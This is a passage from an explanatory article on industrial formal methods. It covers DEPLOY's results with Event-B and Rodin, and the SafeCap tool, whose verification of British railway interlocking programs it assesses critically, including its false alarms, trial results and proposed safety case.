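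Let m be the current mode, s(u) the state of a unit u, and R(m, u) the state that mode m requires of it. In simplified form, the invariant is:

if no change of mode is under way, then s(u) = R(m, u) for every unit u.

An abstract model can represent a mode change as a single step, but a refined model has to include the separate commands sent to the units, any of which may fail halfway. The proof must show that the units match the mode again when the change is over.

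The design places a mode manager above several unit managers. A unit manager that detects an error either handles it or reports it to the mode manager, which then usually falls back to a less demanding mode. Similarly, a nested CA action that cannot recover signals an exception to the action around it. To choose the fallback for each mode, the researchers adapted *failure modes and effects analysis*, a standard technique in which engineers list how each component can fail, what would follow and how the system should respond. They then expressed the results in Event-B.

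According to the final assessment's account of the refinement study, the approach scaled well to a complex control system. Elsewhere in the same chapter, however, the company says that a "serious lack of scalability" discouraged industrial use of Rodin, mainly because medium-sized models used far too much memory. Both may be right, since a well-chosen series of refinements keeps the individual proofs small, and the company's direct translation had no such structure. Designing such a series takes skill, but all five people who did most of the company's work had a research background in formal methods, so lack of training does not fully explain the company's difficulties.

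A later version, which Newcastle and Åbo Akademi suggested in December 2010, spread control over several computers that had to agree on the mode. The company designed a protocol for this but could not prove its invariants in Rodin. ProB checked the protocol for three modes and two computers. The errors it found were mismatches between the Event-B model and the written specification. An error in the specification itself was found by reading alone. ProB ran out of memory with three computers. Another model checker then ran for weeks on several processors and found no violation within a limited number of steps, which left the protocol unproved for larger groups.

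The company also rebuilt part of its BepiColombo model with the modularisation plug-in. The rebuild met its aims, except perhaps keeping the proof effort reasonable. By 2012 almost a third of the staff had tried the tools. The company still expected formal methods to be useful in space software once they offered more powerful and more automatic verification.

### Lessons and wider use

DEPLOY fell short of its 2008 promise. Siemens used ProB in real projects and SAP was preparing to use its test generator, but no partner had made Event-B proof a routine part of product development. Romanovsky's 2012 paper on the project's legacy, *Deployment of Formal Methods in Industry*, still counts DEPLOY among the most significant efforts to understand the difficulties of bringing formal methods into companies. The claim is fair because the project's reports are unusually frank about what did not work.

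Romanovsky and the British software engineer Martyn Thomas edited a book on the results, *Industrial Deployment of System Engineering Methods* (2013). It presents formal methods as a way to improve dependability by encouraging engineers to formalise where this is useful, not as the main driver of development. One chapter, by the Brazilian railway supplier AeS, describes this selective use. The chapter also appears in Lecomte, Romanovsky and colleagues (2012), *D15.5 Final Dissemination/Exploitation Report*. AeS formalised a one-page specification for a device that stops a train if the driver is incapacitated. So much information turned out to be missing that the engineers had to make assumptions and check them with the customer.

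AeS, Bosch and Space Systems Finland all found that formal work improved their requirements, and their agreement across three industries is some evidence of a benefit. But none of them had a second team carefully review the same requirements without formal methods, so part of the benefit may have come simply from close reading. The reports also come from people who had built the tools or had joined the project to try them. The San Juan test is stronger evidence, because Siemens already knew of errors that the researchers did not, but it was a single case and cannot reveal errors that both ProB and the manual inspection missed.

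According to Newcastle University's profile of Romanovsky, companies in Europe, China, Japan, Canada and Brazil now use Rodin widely. Some company use is well documented. Besides the DEPLOY partners and AeS, the Event-B wiki's *Industrial Projects* lists work at Thales in Germany and a Japanese project in which six companies, including Fujitsu, Hitachi and Toshiba, applied Event-B and other formal methods to an industrial development. The wiki belongs to the Event-B community, though, and its list does not show how many companies kept using Rodin afterwards. DEPLOY's own survey of users, which had drawn more than 200 answers by 2012, found that the typical user was an academic doing research.

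## Verification in live railway projects: SafeCap

DEPLOY's clearest success was a tool that checked data Siemens already had to produce and gave its engineers little extra work. SafeCap applies the same idea to interlockings on Britain's main lines.

To let a train through, a signaller asks the interlocking for a *route*, a path from one signal to another. If no conflicting route is in use, the interlocking moves and locks the points, the movable rails that steer trains from one track to another. It allows the signal to change from red only after the points are locked. In early interlockings, pulling one lever mechanically blocked others. Electrical relays and then computers replaced this mechanical locking.

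Solid State Interlocking (SSI), which British Rail and two suppliers developed in the 1980s, is the main computer-based interlocking on Britain's main lines. Every SSI runs the same core software, and a site-specific program configures it for the local tracks, points and signals. Signalling engineers call this program "data", but it consists of conditions and commands. Minkowitz (2019), in *Rule-Directed Safety Validation of SSI-Based Interlocking Application Data Models*, gives an example from the signalling manufacturer Alstom. The program sets route 5 and commands points 2 if the route is available and the points are either in the right position or free to move. Another part of the program defines "free to move", and if that definition omits a track section, the points could move under a train.

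The interlocking repeatedly reads the state of the equipment, works out a response and sends commands. SafeCap checks the site program, which determines the response. The hardware and wiring need separate checks.

### Why manual checking is slow

In a 2019 tutorial, *Automated formal verification of railway signalling interlockings*, Iliasov and Taylor described the usual procedure for producing and checking an interlocking program. One engineer draws up a table of conditions for the routes, and another checks it. A third writes the program, and a fourth checks it. A tester then tries out the program, and someone does a "due diligence" check for the railway. Anyone who finds a mistake sends the work back, so an early error can delay the work by weeks.

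Testers use a simulator, but Minkowitz considers it almost impossible to create scenarios for every exceptional circumstance that could make the railway unsafe. Some faulty programs had already reached the railway. All the reported incidents came from wrong conditions for moving points. Network Rail, which runs Britain's main lines, began requiring its suppliers to use automatic checks.

Taylor, Iliasov and colleagues (2019) argue in *Driving Efficiency & Resilience to Human Error* that the problem is growing. Engineers could realistically check every state of a relay circuit, but even a simple computer-based interlocking has far too many states. Automation also leaves fewer people who could notice an unsafe command. The paper's best-known example, the 1988 Clapham crash, fits SafeCap less well, because the interlocking let one train run into the back of another due to faulty wiring, which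 SafeCap does not examine.

### From capacity research to a commercial tool

SafeCap began as a research project on fitting more trains through busy stations and junctions. Its partners were Swansea University and the signalling company Invensys Rail. *SAFECAP domain language for reasoning about safety and capacity* (Iliasov and Romanovsky, 2012) presented a graphical language for describing tracks, routes and signalling rules. An engineer could change a layout, estimate the effect on traffic and check that it was still safe.

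The rule that a train must always be able to stop within the free track ahead shows how safety and capacity interact. If a train brakes at b metres per second squared and has L metres free, its speed must not exceed √(2bL). With b = 0.5, a kilometre of free track allows about 114 km/h, and half a kilometre about 80 km/h. Trains can therefore run closer together only if they run more slowly. The language left out equipment failures and driver errors, a striking omission given Romanovsky's earlier work. They were left out because most failures disrupt traffic so badly that it was hard to define a useful measure of capacity for them.

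Between 2015 and 2017 Romanovsky also worked with Luke Martin on software that advises railway staff about delays. *A Formal Approach to Designing Reliable Advisory Systems* (Martin and Romanovsky, 2016) describes a system that combines live traffic data with stored expert knowledge to predict delays and suggest new routes or timings. It had to advise staff within two to five minutes, and a human made the final decision. To use their method, a designer first describes the system's components, then adds deadlines where they matter and a Markov model, which assigns probabilities to moves between working and failed states. The designer then expresses the result in SPARK, a version of Ada built for proof, and proves that the design obeys its constraints. Such a proof can rule out some malfunctions, but it cannot show that the advice is good. Siemens and EPSRC sponsored the work as a doctoral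 project.

From about 2016 a team of computer scientists and signalling engineers turned SafeCap into a tool for checking SSI programs. Romanovsky and Alexei Iliasov worked on it with Linas Laibinis, later at Vilnius University, and Dominic Taylor, a signalling engineer at the consultancy Systra Scott Lister. Iliasov, Taylor and Laibinis (2018), among others, described the prototype. The team later removed the simulation and capacity functions and replaced all the general-purpose provers with its own prover.

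The team wanted signalling engineers to be able to use the tool without learning any formal notation, as SAP had wanted for its developers in DEPLOY. The tool took much more work than the team had foreseen. In *The SafeCap trajectory*, Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues (2023) describe a substantial gap between the academic prototype and a tool fit for industry, and say that it is often impossible to know all the requirements for such a tool in advance.

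### How SafeCap checks a program

*Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs* (Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) is the fullest public account of the method and its use.

1. An engineer enters the track plan in SafeCap's editor, because most British plans exist only as PDF images or drawing files. The tool converts it into mathematical relations, such as which track sections lie over which points.
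2. SafeCap translates the site program into *state transitions*, each with a condition and the changes that follow. The SSI language has no loops, so this produces a finite list.
3. For every pair of a safety invariant and a transition, the tool generates a proof obligation that the transition preserves the invariant.
4. The prover tries to prove each obligation.
5. If a proof fails, a report shows the relevant lines of the program and part of the track plan.

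The invariants come from railway standards. One Network Rail rule forbids points to move while a train is detected on them. A signalling engineer first writes such a rule in plain English and then rewrites it to a fixed pattern that removes ambiguities. A specialist translates the result into logic. Let c(p) be the commanded position of points p before a transition and c′(p) the position afterwards. The invariant is:

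if c′(p) ≠ c(p), then every track section over p is proved clear.

Suppose points 2 lie over sections A and B, and the program moves them whenever someone requests route 5 and A is clear. The proof obligation then comes down to this:

A is clear implies that A and B are both clear.

This is false, since a train may be standing on B. If the programmer adds a test for B, the statement becomes true regardless of the state of the rest of the railway. The prover can therefore ignore nearly all the other signals, routes and points, which is why the method can handle large stations.

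The 2022 paper lists three recent projects, each checked against 55 invariants on a 16-core computer. The number of proof obligations is the number of invariants times the number of transitions, so project X has 55 × 11,078 = 609,290.

| Project | Routes | State transitions | Proof obligations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 140 | 11,078 | 609,290 | 37 s |
| Y | 64 | 4,462 | 245,410 | 3 s |
| Z | 190 | 112,560 | 6,190,800 | 265 s |

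An interlocking of this kind may have about 2²⁰⁰⁰ possible states, a number with 603 digits, so no computer could check them one by one. Each extra yes-or-no variable doubles the number of states, while each extra transition adds only 55 obligations. Ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues (2026) explain in *A History of Formal Methods in Railways* that some newer model checkers also avoid exploring every state, by combining a limited search with induction.

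Project Z has only about a third more routes than X but ten times as many transitions. Iliasov and colleagues found that how engineers write a program affects verification time more than the size of the layout does. The hardest cases often involve "swinging overlaps". An overlap is a stretch of track beyond a red signal, kept free in case a driver brakes too late, and a swinging overlap can switch from one branch to another.

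### False alarms

The method that makes SafeCap this fast can also make it report dangers that could never arise. James, Moller and Roggenbach describe the problem in *Software Model Checking of Interlocking Programs*, drawing on their work at Swansea with Siemens. An inductive proof has to cover every state that satisfies the invariant, including states the system can never reach. If an unreachable state leads to an unsafe one, the proof fails although the railway is safe.

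SSI programs are prone to such false alarms because their designers had to save computing power. When a route crosses several sections, the program may test only that the last one is free. This is safe if the interlocking locks all the sections together and always releases the last one after the others, but that order of release has to be proved. The team therefore adds it as another invariant, proves this invariant separately and uses it in the first proof.

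Taylor and colleagues wrote in 2019 that such techniques had eliminated all the false alarms seen so far. By 2022, after many more projects, false alarms were again a regular category of result. Iliasov and colleagues put the rate at less than one in 10,000 true obligations. At that rate, engineers could still have to investigate up to about 60 failed proofs for project X and 600 for project Z, though several may have the same cause.

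Removing false alarms is risky because an invariant with too many exceptions could miss a real error. *Safety Invariant Engineering for Interlocking Verification* (Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) describes a systematic way to develop invariants, which includes deriving them from the standards, reducing false alarms, reporting every possible violation and retesting after changes. Retesting matters most for this risk because it can show whether a revised invariant still catches the errors that the old one caught.

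### Results on real interlockings

In the 2019 trials, Taylor and colleagues used SafeCap to check five real layouts against 29 invariants. It found all 14 known errors, 12 of which the team had planted. The other two were real errors from programs not in service, and according to Iliasov and Taylor, they would have let points move under a train.

The trials also found risks that nobody had been looking for. In one case, an interlocking would set and cancel routes at its neighbour's request without making its own checks. This was safe as long as the neighbour made the checks, but an engineer who later changed the neighbour's program might not know that another interlocking depended on them.

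By early 2022, the team had checked 26 interlockings from several suppliers and design offices. Six of the checks were trials, some with planted errors, and 20 were commercial jobs on live signalling projects. The reported violations fell into four classes.

| Class | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Error | A mistake that engineers must correct |
| Vulnerability | Safe now, but a change elsewhere in the program could make it unsafe |
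| Intentional violation | A deliberate exception, for example to let one train couple to another |
| False positive | A reported violation where there is none |

Iliasov and colleagues do not say how many violations fell into each class, so the published results don't show how many real errors SafeCap found in the 20 commercial projects, or how many of those the manual checks would have missed. The planted errors show that the tool finds the kinds of error it looks for, but they are weak evidence about other kinds, because the team chose them to match principles that SafeCap covers.

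Only the proofs are fully automated. A formal methods specialist may have to adjust the invariants or the prover for a project, and a signalling engineer sorts the violations and leads the writing of the final report. Someone also has to match the names in the program to those on the track plan, because they often differ. The whole job takes a couple of days, according to *SafeCap*, a page by SYSTRA, the consultancy that helped to develop the tool. That is still much faster than manual checking, which takes weeks, and it is a fairer figure to compare than the 37 seconds for project X.

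The reports have also had to become more precise. Iliasov, Laibinis and colleagues (2022) explain in *Safety Invariant Verification that Meets Engineers’ Expectations* that an engineer needs to know where and why an invariant fails, not only that it fails, and that the report has not left out other failures. The team therefore developed a way to derive a list of all the potential errors under each invariant and check them one by one.

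### Outside assessment

All these results come from the tool's developers, some of whom also sell services based on it. The closest thing to an independent assessment is the SSI-Applications Group's approval of SafeCap for British signalling projects. The group, a cross-industry body led by Network Rail, approved it after trials on real projects that were not live. The approval matters because Network Rail bears much of the cost if an interlocking is wrong, but approving an extra check takes less evidence than approving a replacement for existing ones.

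The 2026 history by ter Beek and colleagues provides no independent support for SafeCap's results. It cites SafeCap as an example of a railway-specific language, but its account of industrial interlocking verification concentrates on other tools, such as those from the French company Systerel and from Prover Technology, whose users include Network Rail. Thierry Lecomte, one of the co-authors, has edited books with Romanovsky, so the brief mention is unlikely to come from ignorance of his work. The history is openly selective and gives most space to the B method and model checking, whereas SafeCap relies on theorem proving, so its limited coverage of SafeCap is not a negative verdict.

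Minkowitz, who does not mention SafeCap, reports that most solutions proposed in the field had failed to convince Network Rail, some because they relied on general-purpose theorem provers that needed specialist users and seemed impractical for large interlockings. SafeCap addresses those objections by having its own prover and using the engineers' notation. Alstom instead built a tool that searches for a sequence of events leading to an unsafe state. It needed a few minutes to check all the points in a medium-sized area, but several days for one set of points with complicated movements across a boundary between interlockings. However, it can examine neighbouring interlockings together, which helps with the kind of hidden dependence that SafeCap found in 2019. A fair comparison would run both tools on the same programs, with errors planted by someone outside both teams.

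### Could it replace manual checks?

In 2022 SafeCap was only advisory. Engineers still carried out all the usual checks and tests, so they could later find an error that SafeCap had missed. If the tool replaced those checks, the same error might reach the railway. But replacing some of them could save much more money. In 2019 Iliasov and Taylor forecast savings of 5 to 10 per cent from the advisory service, and 30 to 50 per cent if a safety case allowed the tool to replace some checking and testing.

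The safety case has to support two claims. The first is that the tool reads the program correctly and reports every violation of its invariants. The second is that the invariants correctly express the signalling standards. Iliasov and colleagues planned to trace each invariant to a clause in a standard and, where one principle depends on another, to set out the argument in diagrams. The case also has to state its assumptions, for example that the equipment on the ground matches the plan and that the wiring matches the program. The team intended to extend the case in stages as companies came to depend more on the tool.

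Laibinis, Iliasov and Romanovsky (2025) advanced work on the first claim in *Proof Semantics of Railway Interlocking*. They used Coq, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs, to formalise SafeCap's rules of inference and the way it derives proof obligations. This reduces the risk that the method is unsound, but does not by itself prove that SafeCap's code follows the rules. Rechecking each finished proof with a separate program would help with that, and Taylor and colleagues note that such checking is quick.

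The second claim depends on knowing which safety principles the tool has checked. Swansea's work with Siemens uses about 350, while SafeCap used 55 in 2022. The two numbers are not directly comparable, since the systems differ and one rule can be split into several, but the difference illustrates why calling an interlocking "verified" means little without a list of the principles checked. In *Configurable Interlocking Verification*, Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues (2025) propose named sets of properties, called *dialects*, for different railways and versions of their standards. A company could then see which checks SafeCap had made and which the company still had to make. Even a complete dialect would cover only part of what engineers must verify in an interlocking's configuration.

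There is no sign that anyone has yet accepted a safety case for replacing manual checks with SafeCap. SYSTRA still describes it as a plan on its undated page, and the published summaries of the team's papers from 2023 to 2025 mention live projects but no accepted case. The signalling suppliers would make the decision. Because the team considers the change significant under European safety rules, an independent body would also have to assess the risks, which would give SafeCap the outside scrutiny that its published results lack.
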